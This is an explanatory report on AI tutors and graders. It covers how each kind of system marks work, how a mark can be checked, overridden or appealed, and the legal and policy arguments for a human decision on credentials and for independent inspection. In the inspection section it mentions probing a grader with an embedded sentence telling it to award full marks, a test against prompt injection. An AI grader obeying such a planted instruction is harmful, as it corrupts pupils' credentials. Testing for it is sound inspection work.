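# Whether AI tutors and graders need independent inspection and a human veto over credentials

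## How AI tutors and graders work, and where people can check them

Schools, universities and examination boards use AI to teach pupils and mark their work, and some of those marks determine who gets diplomas, university places and professional licences. People disagree about whether someone other than the maker should inspect these systems, whether a person must be able to refuse or reverse any result that affects these outcomes, and who is responsible when a result is wrong.

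An AI tutor is software that teaches through conversation or adaptive exercises and responds to what the pupil does, but does not award marks that count. An AI grader produces a mark, a score or a pass/fail proposal for a pupil's work. A credential is a recorded result that others rely on, such as an examination grade, a degree class or a licence. Marking is high-stakes when its result affects a credential, a place or a school's official rating. The provider is the organisation that makes or sells a system, and the deployer is the school or board that uses it.

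*Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces machine marking to the test-scoring machines that IBM introduced in the 1940s. Software now marks written answers too. In spring 2024 Texas ran 9,690,388 answers from its state reading and language arts tests through an automated engine, and human readers set the final score on 28.2 per cent of them, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*. England's examinations regulator, Ofqual, does not accept AI as a sole marker. Large language models, the newest of these tools, can mark a question without any training on answers to it.

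### How a grader reaches a mark

The simplest grader applies a fixed rule, such as one mark for "oxygen" or a listed misspelling of it, and none for anything else. Longer answers need a more elaborate method. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper by Williamson that Ofqual published in January 2026, gives the fullest comparison of the options.

A feature-based engine starts from scripts that people have already marked. Software measures features of each script, such as grammatical errors, range of vocabulary or sentence length, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. The engine then measures the same features in a new essay and applies those weights. *e-rater® Scoring Engine*, an account by the American testing organisation ETS of its own product, describes this method and adds that the engine cannot read. The same script always gets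 the same mark, and an expert can trace which features raised or lowered it. However, the mark can still depend on something irrelevant. Williamson notes that designers may include the length of an answer because it brings the marks closer to human ones, even when the question does not test length.

The Texas engine does several further calculations with the features. According to *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts*, a guide from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres, the engine's training material is about 3,000 hand-scored answers, plus model answers that people selected. For the ideas in an essay, which a reader scores from 0 to 3, the engine runs two models. One predicts the first human reader's score and the other the second reader's, and the pupil receives the total. Each model assigns a probability to every score. Suppose, with invented figures, that the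 first model gives 0.1 to a zero, 0.6 to a 1 and 0.3 to a 2, and the second gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both models favour a 1, which would make a total of 2. But a total of 3 can come from 1 and 2 or from 2 and 1, with a combined probability of 0.39, against 0.37 for a total of 2, so the engine awards 3. It also computes a confidence value, an estimate of how likely its score is to match a human reader's. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), answers with low confidence values, which are often on the border between two scores, go to people.

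A neural model works without the hand-picked list. Developers give it the text as numbers, along with the human marks, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights, which can number in the billions, until its output comes close to those marks. Some developers train such a network from scratch. Others take a language model already trained on a large amount of general text, such as Google's BERT, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on marked scripts. Either way, the examiners' judgement reaches the model only through the scripts they marked. A network trained from scratch gives the same script the same mark every time. A fine-tuned language model may not, though Williamson rates it more consistent than a prompted one. Experts cannot trace how the weights in either kind of model combined to produce a 14 rather than a 15. Without further investigation, nobody could even rule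 out that the model based its mark on the first half of an answer and ignored the rest.

A prompted language model can mark answers without being trained on marked scripts. This is a large attraction for England's exam boards, which write new questions for each session and hardly ever try them out first, so they seldom have marked answers to train on. Someone writes a prompt containing the mark scheme, the pupil's answer and perhaps a few marked examples, and the model generates text that includes a mark. The mark scheme stays in the prompt and never becomes part of the model. However, the same prompt can produce different marks, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, and the provider may update the model without notice. The model can also make errors that no examiner would. Williamson cites research in which such a grader could return a punctuation character instead of a number.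 The model will give reasons for its mark on request, but these are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the mark.

Williamson sets out the differences roughly as follows.

| | Feature-based engine | Neural network trained on marked scripts | Fine-tuned language model | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same script, same mark every time | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
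| Experts can fully trace the mark | Yes | No | No | No |
| Builders control the training data | Yes | Yes | Only the fine-tuning data | No |
| Possible bias from human marking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Possible bias from other training data | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" answers in the first row hold only while the model stays the same. During the 2024 session Cambium Assessment, the company behind the Texas engine, retrained every model on fresh human-scored answers and then rescored all the responses, so an answer's final machine score could differ from its first. An engine can also be consistent but wrong, because it can repeat the same mistake on every script. Only trials can show how closely machine marks match human ones.

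### What an AI tutor does

An AI tutor runs in a loop. The pupil does something, then the software updates its record of the pupil and chooses what to present next.

An adaptive exercise program records only the pupil's answer, the time taken and the hints requested. Many such programs store a probability that the pupil has mastered each skill. Suppose the program puts the chance that a pupil can add fractions at 40 per cent. Suppose also that it is set to expect a pupil who can add fractions to slip one time in ten, and one who cannot to guess right one time in five. After a correct answer, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to 75 per cent (0.36 divided by the sum of 0.36 and 0.12). After a wrong answer, the estimate drops to about 8 per cent. The program may then raise the estimate a little to account for what the pupil learned from the exercise. Once the estimate passes a threshold, often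 95 per cent, the program moves on to the next skill. A teacher can inspect every step, including the assumed rates of slipping and guessing, which may be wrong for a particular class.

A conversational tutor uses a language model to generate each reply from the provider's standing instructions (such as to give hints and withhold the answer), the conversation so far and sometimes the lesson text. Khanmigo, which Williamson lists among the products built on OpenAI's GPT-4, is one example. No one can look up a rule that explains why such a tutor gave a hint at one point and a full explanation at another, because the model generates its replies word by word, as a prompted grader generates its mark. The transcript may be the only record. Some tutors also keep a running summary of the pupil's strengths and errors and use it in later conversations, so a mistaken entry can affect weeks of teaching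 without ever appearing as a mark.

### Feedback, grades and credentials

Formative assessment gives a pupil feedback to improve a piece of work, and summative assessment gives a grade that records how good the work was. A grade becomes a credential, or part of one, when it enters a record that outsiders rely on. The same software can produce both the feedback and the grade, whether or not the grade enters such a record.

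Tian and colleagues studied one product used for both tutoring and grading in a seven-week pilot in Washington state. Nineteen teachers set assessments on a platform called Colleague AI, and pupils in 33 classrooms submitted 936 pieces of work. Each teacher chose whether pupils could read the AI's comments and resubmit (formative) or submit only once (summative). The teacher then reviewed the AI's output and returned a grade. One marine biology teacher found that the tool had scored some pupils out of 20 on an assessment set out of 10. Such an error matters less in a practice draft than in a term grade, where it goes on the pupil's record unless the teacher catches it.

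ETS uses the same essay engine in Criterion, a practice service that gives pupils a score and comments on their errors, and in the GRE and TOEFL, where it contributes to scores alongside human ratings. Universities use those test scores in admissions. An AI tutor's estimates can also move from practice to grading. An estimate of 75 per cent mastery only selects exercises until a school decides to count it for a tenth of the course grade. That decision requires no change to the code, so nothing in the software prompts anyone to repeat the checks that sufficed for practice.

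### One essay, from submission to diploma

Leila, a hypothetical 18-year-old pupil, writes a history essay by hand for her school-leaving diploma. The essay carries 25 marks, and she needs 16 for the grade her university place depends on. Her examination board has bought a grader that prompts a general language model with the board's mark scheme.

The first check can happen before purchase, when the provider tries the grader on sample essays and declares that it meets a list of requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for such checks, calls this self-assessment first-party, even if the provider hires a consultant who works under its control. The performance figures for Texas in 2024 are partly first-party, because Cambium tested its own engine against human readers, under the state agency's direction. Leila's board can also run its own trial on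 last year's essays, which is a second-party check because the board has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest. StandardsPortal, an American guide to standards practice, defines certification as a third party's formal statement that a product, process or person has met specified requirements. A certificate gives the board little assurance about Leila's essay if those requirements leave out handwritten scripts or if the provider replaces the model in May.

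Inspection is a looser word. ISO/IEC use it for examining something to determine whether it meets detailed requirements or, by professional judgement, general ones, and a manufacturer can inspect its own goods. The dispute over schools concerns independent inspection, by a body that did not make the grader, does not sell it or depend on its success, and can publish or act on its findings. Such a body could examine the grader before the board buys it, during the marking or years later. The numbered labels do not correspond exactly to this kind of independence. ISO/IEC give regulators that protect consumers as examples of organisations representing users, so a check by a public regulator would be second-party even if the regulator were independent of the provider.

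After the examination, a scanner copies Leila's script and software turns the handwriting into text. Williamson warns that recognition software built on language models may replace a rare word with a common one or correct a mistake without flagging it. The grader would then mark a slightly different essay from the one Leila wrote. Automatic screening may come next. In the 2024 Texas tests, an essay received a zero without any human reading it if it had eight words or fewer, or if 80 per cent of its text matched the passage, prompt or directions. Those two rules applied to 15 per cent of essays by third-graders, who are eight or nine years old.

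Leila's essay passes the screening, and the grader gives it 14. How a person can then intervene depends on the design the board has chosen. Under parallel marking, an examiner marks the essay without seeing the 14 and gives it 18. The gap exceeds the board's limit of three marks, so a senior examiner reads the essay and settles on 17. If the board had instead asked examiners to review each machine mark, the examiner would have seen the 14 on opening the script. This might have pulled the examiner's judgement towards 14, an effect known as anchoring. Williamson sees no gain in efficiency from reviewing every mark this way.

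Second-marking a sample costs less. If the board samples one script in ten, there is a nine in ten chance that nobody reads Leila's, and if the sample reveals a bad mark on someone else's script, the board has to decide whether to re-mark everyone's. Texas sends human readers a random sample of roughly a tenth of answers, plus those with unusual patterns or low confidence values. The readers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final.

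An override is when a person changes or disregards one output of the system, as the senior examiner does in replacing Leila's 14 with 17. A veto is a rule about when results take effect. It requires a person with authority to accept each result before it reaches a credential, or at least allows such a person to block it. If examiners can only override, Leila's 14 stands unless somebody notices it, whereas a rule requiring acceptance keeps it provisional until somebody signs. But a chief examiner who approves 40,000 history marks after studying the averages and the spread has accepted Leila's mark without reading her essay. Williamson leaves open how far such statistical monitoring counts as human review.

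A kill switch halts the whole system. Suppose that in the second week of marking, the board finds that the grader is giving low marks to any essay with long quotations, perhaps because the provider has updated the model. The board stops the grader, and examiners mark the remaining scripts. Stopping it doesn't correct the marks already given, so someone must find and rescore the affected essays. The board can use the switch only if enough examiners are on call in the short time between the examination and the results.

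The European Union's AI Act treats these powers separately. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, which include software for evaluating learning outcomes. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Something close to a veto appears only for remote biometric identification, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

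Suppose instead that nobody intervened and Leila finds the 14 in her results. Her remedy is an appeal, which usually means rescoring. In Texas, the school district makes the request, a human reader scores the answer again, and the state waives the fee if the score changes, according to the Texas Education Agency. Since December 2025, Texas has also rescored essays in the reading and language arts tests without a request when the pupil's raw score is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). Leila is two marks short, so such a rule would not cover her and she would have to ask for a rescore.

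Two years later, when a university already has the diploma on file, an auditor may want to check whether that summer's marks were sound. An audit gathers information about a system and evaluates it against requirements fixed beforehand. The auditor needs the scanned page, the recognised text, the prompt, the model version, every mark and the name of anyone who changed one. If the board had used a feature-based engine, the auditor could recompute the 14 and identify the features that produced it. A stored neural network, trained from scratch, would return the same 14 without the reasons. The board instead used a prompted model, which may return 14 or 16 when run again. If the provider has withdrawn that version, nobody can rerun it, and the auditor has only the records the board kept.

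## The case for a human decision on every grade that counts

Supporters of this position hold that every grade that affects a credential should be the judgment of someone with the right expertise who has read the work. Most of them accept software that comments on drafts or flags scripts an examiner may have misjudged.

A duty to decide is stricter than a veto. Under such a duty, Leila has no mark until an examiner has read her essay and given it one. Under a veto, somebody can approve the machine's mark of 14 without reading the essay, or, in a weaker form, the mark stands unless somebody blocks it. Many rules that officials describe as keeping a human in charge of grades require much less than a decision.

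### Ofqual's rule

England's examination rules come close to requiring a person to decide each grade. Ofqual's General Conditions of Recognition bind the roughly 240 organisations that award regulated qualifications. They require assessors to understand the marking criteria and apply them accurately and consistently. They also define an assessor as a person who marks work or reviews marking, so an organisation that left the marking to software would have no assessor. Ofqual (2024) reports in its policy paper on AI that it wrote to every awarding organisation in September 2023 to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks the regulations.

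Ofqual's policy paper gives a legal reason and a precautionary reason for not allowing AI as a sole marker. The legal reason is that Ofqual's conditions require a human judgement in marking decisions. The precautionary reason is the risk of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency in a system that issues about 11 million certificates a year, on which employers and universities rely. Better evidence could remove the precautionary reason, and Ofqual says it would need more before it could accept AI as a sole marker. The legal reason will stand, whatever the evidence, until Ofqual rewrites its conditions, which the policy says it may do.

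The rule does not cover a computer that marks from a matrix of answers set by human experts, because Ofqual does not count that as AI. Ofqual also encourages the use of AI to check human marking. Its position is less clear when AI and examiners share the marking. The policy paper rules out AI as a "sole marker", while Williamson writes in the January 2026 working paper that a "sole or primary marker" would not comply. A board whose software marked everything, with examiners second-marking one script in ten, might argue that AI was not its sole marker, but AI would be the sole marker of the other nine.

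Williamson also gives reasons for caution that would remain even if machine marks closely matched human ones. Language models produce fluent text without really understanding it, and their stated confidence may not match how often they are right. If examiners mark less, the profession may lose the expertise that good marking depends on. Schools may coach pupils to write for the machine, and exam boards may gradually favour questions that machines mark well.

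Even so, Williamson accepts that "principled arguments exist" for AI marking in high-stakes assessments, given the right conditions and safeguards. In Williamson's view, AI marking still lacks evidence specific to each qualification, its candidates and its types of question. This is a large concession, because if a mark could be legitimate only as a human judgement, no safeguard could make up for the absence of one. Ofqual's present rule gives supporters of a human decision the result they want, but its own researcher leaves room for a different rule later.

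### Judgement, reasons and trust

The case for a permanent rule begins with the claim that a person must decide any mark that shapes someone's life. A mark scheme may reward a convincing argument, but it cannot list every argument that might convince, so an examiner has to decide whether a pupil's odd explanation of the First World War is original or just wrong. Software that predicts what examiners would say estimates the answer from their decisions about other people's essays, without judging this one.

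Plenty of marking involves no such decision. Williamson describes markers as matching, scanning, scrutinising and evaluating, and matching a one-word answer to a list takes very little judgement. Machines have marked multiple-choice papers for decades, and few people object to the lack of human judgement. Critics add that a pupil is owed an accurate mark, whatever produces it. Supporters can reply by limiting their claim to work that calls for evaluation. That creates a difficulty, because judgement is then most needed where examiners are most likely to disagree. Williamson notes that the freer the question, the harder it is to mark consistently. The narrower claim supports a human decision on essays, portfolios and dissertations, but not on every grade that counts.

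Supporters also say that only a person can give reasons for a mark and be answerable for them. An examiner who tells a senior colleague that Leila lost marks for ignoring the economic evidence has to treat the next script the same way, and the board can retrain or drop an examiner who doesn't. The reasons a language model gives may not match how it reached Leila's mark of 14, and they don't bind it to mark the next script consistently.

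People also explain their decisions after the event, and not always accurately. In a large public examination the pupil never meets the examiner, who may have left only a number and a few ticks. A feature-based engine looks better in this respect, since an expert can trace exactly what changed the mark. Supporters of human grading can answer that tracing a mark to sentence length explains it without justifying it, because a justification has to refer to what the question was testing. That seems right, but a regulator can hold an examination board responsible for marks that no individual gave, and can make the board explain and correct them. The demand for reasons is therefore a good argument for having experts who can justify or change a contested mark, but a weaker one for having them mark every script.

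Public trust is harder to assess. A grade is useful because strangers accept it, and Williamson describes qualifications as social contracts whose standing could suffer if AI reduces accountability or merely seems to. Even an accurate AI grader could devalue a diploma if employers didn't trust the grading. But AI marking could also increase trust. Williamson lists greater perceived fairness among the motives for adopting it, and a pupil who suspects a teacher of favouritism might well prefer to be marked by AI.

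Public opposition to AI marking is a reason to go slowly, but opinions change, and a permanent rule needs a firmer basis. Jim Dickinson, an editor at the higher-education site Wonkhe, writes in *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) that students tend to oppose AI marking vehemently when asked about it. He gives this little weight because the questions don't specify the kind of marking or whether a person stays involved. Trust also depends on whether people actually check the marks. Pupils who discovered that examiners had been approving machine marks without reading them would probably trust the result less than if the exam board had announced machine marking from the start.

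### What an appeal reviews

The remaining premise is that an appeal needs a judgement to review. Texas seems to be a counterexample, because a human reader there scores a contested answer from scratch, whether a person or the engine scored it first.

In England, Ofqual's rules for GCSEs and A levels, the main school examinations at 16 and 18, allow a reviewer to change a mark only to correct an error. Where a question calls for academic judgement, a mark counts as an error only if no examiner could reasonably have given it. If software gives an essay 14 and the reviewer would have given 16 but finds 14 defensible, the 14 stands. The rule is meant to respect the first examiner's judgement, but it would protect the software's mark even though no examiner had marked the essay.

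A board could solve this by offering a fresh human mark to every pupil who appeals. But then only those pupils would get a human marker, which favours families and schools that know how to appeal and can risk the fee. So the premise holds only for appeal systems that defer to the original marker rather than simply marking again.

### Academic judgement in universities

Universities in England receive even more deference. Section 12 of the Higher Education Act 2004 stops the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which reviews students' complaints in England and Wales, from considering any part of a complaint that concerns academic judgement. The OIA's *Complaints we can and cannot review (Rule 4 and Rule 5)* defines this as judgement on a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential". Marks, degree classes and the adequacy of feedback normally fall within this definition.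 The fairness of procedures, the facts of a complaint, evidence of bias and opinions that academics give outside their competence do not.

The courts draw a similar line. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), a student whose computer had lost her assignment handed in notes copied from a published commentary. The university failed her for plagiarism, then dropped that finding and gave the paper zero. The Court of Appeal held that courts could hear a claim that a university had broken its contract with a student, but would not decide what mark the paper deserved. The law firm Weightmans, in *Are the courts prepared to rule on academic judgement?*, quotes Lord Justice Sedley's view that any judgement by the courts would be "jejune and inappropriate".

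Judges and adjudicators do not review academic judgement because they lack the expert's knowledge. Dickinson argues that this protection depends on an expert having looked at the work and formed a view. A student who cannot dispute the view can still dispute whether anyone formed it, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact. According to Dickinson, the OIA's draft of a new scheme makes this point clearer by describing academic judgement as a decision that only someone with appropriate expertise can make. The OIA has asked for comments on its wording, and any new scheme would take effect in autumn 2027.

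The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (July 2025) summarises a complaint that suggests how such a dispute might go. An MBA student said that a detection tool had identified part of the feedback on a dissertation as AI-written. The university denied using AI. The OIA rejected the complaint, finding it reasonable for the university to trust the marker's account of the marking over an unreliable tool. Two people had marked the dissertation, and an external examiner had confirmed the quality of the assessment.

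Now suppose the marker acknowledges that a model proposed 58 and the marker approved it. The student can argue that no expert judged the dissertation, or that the university departed from its published marking procedure, without having to show that the work deserved 65. The OIA can consider both arguments. It would still not award the 65, but it might recommend that an academic mark the work properly. If the same model had marked 300 other dissertations, the university could face 300 similar requests.

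A university could reply that expert judgement shaped every mark, because academics wrote the criteria, tested the grader and approved the results at an examination board. This reply is weak, because none of them formed a view of this dissertation. A good reply, if true, would be that the marker read the dissertation and agreed with the 58. Dickinson doubts that this would often be true, since a first pass by AI saves time only if the academic does not redo the thinking. Later sections cover experiments on how people check suggested marks.

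So far this is a forecast. The OIA's *Casework note* reports few complaints about AI, almost all from students accused of misconduct. The doctrine is also awkward for supporters of a human marker. They want one because a person can be made to justify a mark, but the law largely prevents outsiders from demanding this in English universities, so a student may find it easier to challenge a mark from a machine than the same mark from a professor.

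### Whether a teacher's click is enough

Data protection law gives pupils a separate basis for objecting to fully automated grades. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice held in the 2017 *Nowak* case that examination answers are personal data. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities give university admission as an example of a significant decision, and a grade that settles admission is hard to distinguish from an admission decision.

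The right has exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person explicitly consents to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention and contest the result. Consent is a doubtful basis in schools, where pupils can seldom refuse freely. Legislation is more realistic, and a government could use it to introduce machine-marked national examinations. Article 22 therefore restricts automated grading but does not generally require people to decide grades.

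An examination board might try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody approve each mark. The Court of Justice ruled on a related case in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and sold the figure to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA replied in general terms and maintained that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise each company could say the other was responsible, and the person would have nobody to ask. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person never invokes it.

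The parallel with grading is close when a provider's software produces a mark and a school enters it. If a low machine mark almost always becomes a low grade, the school is drawing strongly on it, no matter who enters the grade. But unlike a lender, who may have little besides the score to go on, a teacher also has the essay. A teacher who reads it and sometimes disagrees with the machine is using its mark as one piece of evidence. The court has not applied SCHUFA to school marks, and national courts would have to judge how heavily each school relied on the software.

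The European guidelines give a workable test for a teacher's approval of an automated mark. Human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach to Uber, finding that the staff who handled automated decisions to dismiss drivers had played little more than a symbolic part. A teacher who approves thirty marks in a minute fails that test, but one who reads all thirty essays first probably passes, even without changing a mark. The EU's AI Act adds a power to override such systems but does not require anyone to read the essays.

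The United Kingdom has since loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with rules that generally allow significant automated decisions, provided the organisation tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so a decision that a person merely clicks to approve still counts as automated, but such decisions now usually require safeguards instead of being banned. UK courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it. An English pupil's claim to have a person decide an exam mark in the first place therefore depends mainly on Ofqual's definition of an assessor, since data protection law provides for human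 intervention only afterwards.

### American rules on who sets grades

California's AB 2148 received wide attention as a law to keep teaching human. The California Legislature's *AB 2148* defines a public school employee, or a contractor performing services in a public school, as a "natural person", meaning a human being. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*. The bill's history in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026) shows that an earlier draft went much further. It would have protected staff who refused to use educational technology and required that staff be able to turn it off easily. Lawmakers removed those provisions after objections that they could disrupt attendance, grading and special education systems. The California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes what remained as mainly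 a statement of intent.

The law does not mention grades. Under an older provision of California's Education Code, section 49066, the grade the course teacher determines is final, except in cases such as clerical mistake, fraud or incompetence. Together, the two provisions suggest that a human teacher must determine each course grade. They do not settle whether a teacher who copies a machine's mark has determined the grade. Because they concern course grades, they also do not settle who or what may score a statewide test.

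In March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) listed grading among the prohibited uses of AI. The guidance itself, as BK Reader's *NYC Sets Limits on AI Use For Teachers* reproduces it, is less absolute. It says that the "educator of record" determines what a student knows and that AI-generated data is "advisory only", so a teacher could follow it and still look at a machine's score before choosing a grade. The 2026–27 policy, set out in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, seems to rule this out because it bars the use of AI for grading and for decisions on promotion and graduation. Yet Education Week (2026) reported that Samuels said in September that the guidelines for teachers had not changed. The city clearly forbids teachers to hand the decision over to AI, but it has not made clear whether they may consult a suggested mark.

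Oklahoma law restricts how schools use AI to set grades. By 10 June 2026, FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) had counted 71 bills on AI in the classroom across 27 states, 11 of them enacted. Of the seven enacted laws it describes, only Oklahoma's includes such a restriction. Bills in South Carolina and West Virginia would also impose limits, and South Carolina's would bar AI from replacing licensed teachers in grading.

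The Oklahoma Legislature's *Oklahoma Responsible Technology in Schools Act* (2026), which took effect on 1 July, bars schools from using AI tools "as the primary basis for student grading", or for discipline, placement, promotion and other high-stakes decisions. School staff must review AI outputs before using them in instruction, feedback or assessment, and must keep final authority over decisions. They cannot transfer responsibility to the software or its vendor. Taken literally, the review requirement would stop an AI tutor from replying to a pupil until a teacher had read the reply. The state education department reads it more loosely, and the State of Oklahoma's *Guidance and Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence in Oklahoma K-12 Schools* (2026) calls for a human "at key decision points".

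The department also lets AI draft an initial assessment, provided a qualified educator makes the final determination. This brings Oklahoma's rule closer to requiring that a teacher approve a grade than to requiring that a teacher decide it, and it makes the Act's wording hard to apply. Suppose a teacher opens an AI's draft grade, skims the essay and confirms the grade unchanged. The teacher has reviewed the output and exercised final authority, but the software may still have been the "primary basis" for the grade, a term the Act does not define.

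The guidance suggests districts ask vendors whether their products keep an unalterable log of AI outputs alongside the results staff confirmed. Such a log could show how often teachers changed a proposed grade and, if it recorded times, how long they spent on each one. If teachers confirmed thousands of grades in a few seconds each and changed none, their district would find it hard to argue that the software was only helping them.

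## The case for inspection by outsiders

A log of how often teachers change a machine's grades helps only if somebody studies it, and a district that has just paid for the software has little reason to look for faults. Supporters of outside inspection want a body with no stake in the product to do this work. They argue that providers know far more about their products than schools do, and that schools lack both the skill and the access to test them. Some faults show up only across thousands of pupils, so no single school would notice them. The pupils harmed by a faulty product also did not choose it.

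Supporters of outside inspection may disagree about who should decide a grade. Some may want a human examiner to read every script, while others may accept a well-tested AI grader marking alone.

### What a school can find out before it buys

The most recent survey of what providers disclose is *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (September 2026), a brief from EdReports, an American organisation that reviews teaching materials. EdReports chose ten providers, including four of the ten publishers whose materials American schools buy most, and read what they had made public about their AI features. One of the ten cited third-party evidence on how its AI tool affected pupils' results. Two named an independent evaluator for the AI feature, one for a certificate on bias and transparency and the other for a rating of learning quality.

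Most of the other evidence concerned older products. A publisher may have good trials of a course from before it added AI, and some publishers put those results on the page advertising the AI version. Several providers cited membership of industry alliances for responsible AI, which publish principles but do not test products. None of the makers of tutoring and writing tools clearly named the underlying model on its own site.

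EdReports tested no products, and a provider may hold evidence that it shows only to serious buyers. EdReports also hand-picked the ten companies, so they cannot give a reliable percentage for the whole market. But the brief does show how little a school can learn before it contacts a salesperson. According to Bellwether's *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), most measurement of these tools counts things like logins, features used or hours saved, none of which shows whether a grader's marks are right.

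British schools seem no better informed. *A learning curve?* (Samson and Pothong, 2025) reports on a year-long review by the Nuffield Foundation and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. The review found that official help with buying software covered only administrative products. For teaching and learning products, schools had no independent guidance and relied too much on marketing. The review found a case for an expert body to evaluate and audit AI products. It left the question of how to evaluate marking tools rigorously to future research, so a new inspector would have to work out some of its own methods.

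Between September and December 2025, the EDDS Institute, which audits educational technology, checked whether ten platforms widely used in the United Kingdom behaved as their providers' documents claimed. In May 2026 it told the UK Parliament's Education Committee that existing assurance relies on the providers' own paperwork. Providers typically had policies but could not show that the matching controls worked. Several could not produce a complete data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data a system handles. Rules for the AI features were often thin or missing.

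This is stronger evidence than a reading of websites, but the institute carries out the kind of audit it recommends. It has also withheld the providers' names, so nobody can check its findings against the products. Its two sample results are milder than its summary. In one, a maths and spelling platform was rated "strong" on privacy, security and safeguarding and "moderate" on its AI controls. The audits assessed how well a company governs its product and did not measure learning, so a carefully run grader that gave wrong marks might have done well.

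Schools are poorly placed to test AI tutors and graders themselves. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to assess whether an AI tool improves pupils' performance, Education Week reports, but answering that question takes a research team months. Critics of compulsory inspection point out that buyers in most markets know less than sellers and manage with trial periods, references and contracts. That objection is fair for a large examination board, which has statisticians and thousands of marked scripts and can refuse to buy a grader that it cannot test. Even large buyers can be careless, however. Los Angeles paid $3 million for a chatbot from a company called AllHere, which later went bankrupt and whose founder faced fraud charges, although an inspector of the software might have missed the state of the company's finances. Even if every school could test a product competently,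 hundreds of schools would repeat the same work, and one shared inspection would cost less.

Even a board with the skill to test a grader has a financial interest in the result, because it saves money on examiners if the grader passes.

### Faults that no teacher would notice

Suppose an AI grader takes two marks off essays that use certain phrases common among pupils who learned English late, and one pupil in twenty is affected. A class of thirty would have one or two such pupils, and their marks already vary by several points from essay to essay, so the teacher sees nothing odd. Among 100,000 pupils, the fault affects 5,000. If individual marks have a standard deviation of five, chance moves the average of 5,000 marks by only about 0.07, so a loss of two marks is unmistakable. Somebody would still have to re-mark a sample to find out whether the grader was at fault or the essays were weaker.

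The provider holds the same data as an outside inspector and will often see the pattern first. Outside inspection matters when the provider does not look for the pattern or does not disclose what it finds.

Competition may not correct faulty AI grading, because pupils cannot choose their grader. An unhappy customer can change supplier, but a pupil canntake her history paper with another board because she dislikes its grader. Critics reply that pupils do not choose their textbooks or human examiners either, which is true and suggests that the case for oversight applies to all marking. But a faulty AI grader may mark every script in the country wrong in the same way, whereas a careless examiner mismarks a few hundred, and other examiners' marks provide a comparison.

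### What an inspector would examine

Inspection starts with documents because they take little effort to obtain. An inspector can ask for the provider's test results, a description of the training data, the prompt that contains the mark scheme and a list of changes to the model. Missing documents can reveal checks the provider has never done, such as comparing its marks for boys and girls. But an inspector cannot tell from documents alone whether the product behaves as described in the classroom.

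An inspector with a test account can submit work written to test the grader. They can submit the same essay twice to see whether it gets the same mark, then again with padding, a different pupil's name, or a sentence telling the grader to award full marks. They can also press an AI tutor to give away an answer. Brookings' *Making AI work for schools* proposes that providers give qualified third parties this access. These trials can show how a system can fail, but not how often it fails with real pupils, whose essays are less tidy than an inspector's. A provider might also connect the test account to a better version than the one schools use.

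Logs record real use and can show, for example, that marks for one question fell on the day the model changed. Brookings recommends that districts keep logs for at least five years, with the system version attached. But a log holds only what its designer decided to record, and even a complete and orderly log can contain many wrong marks.

Re-marking is the only check that tests the marks directly. Experienced examiners mark a sample of scripts without seeing the machine's scores, and the inspector compares the two sets of marks. Because examiners also disagree with one another, a difference on one script proves little. The inspector needs at least two human marks on each script to know how much disagreement is normal, which makes re-marking the most expensive check.

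Auditors can have different degrees of access to the model itself. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on the data that auditors need, distinguishes black-box access, where the auditor sends in inputs and sees outputs, from white-box access to the whole model, including its weights, with grey-box access in between. With white-box access to a feature-based engine, an inspector could quickly read off how much an essay's length counts. White-box access is less useful for a language model, because experts cannot trace a particular mark to the model's weights. There it mainly lets auditors run tests in bulk and test the parts separately, such as the handwriting software without the grader. Many education companies also build on another firm's model and have no weights to hand over. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a compromise in which auditors run any test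 they like through a remote connection, without seeing the weights.

### How many scripts to re-mark

If 1,400 of 750,000 marks are wrong, roughly as in the Massachusetts scoring fault described in a later section, a script chosen at random has a 748,600 in 750,000 chance, or 0.99813, of having a correct mark. If an inspector re-marks 1,000 random scripts, the chance that all of them have correct marks is 0.99813 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 15 per cent. So roughly one inspection in seven would find no wrong marks. To cut that risk to 5 per cent, the inspector would need about 1,600 scripts, and for 1 per cent about 2,500.

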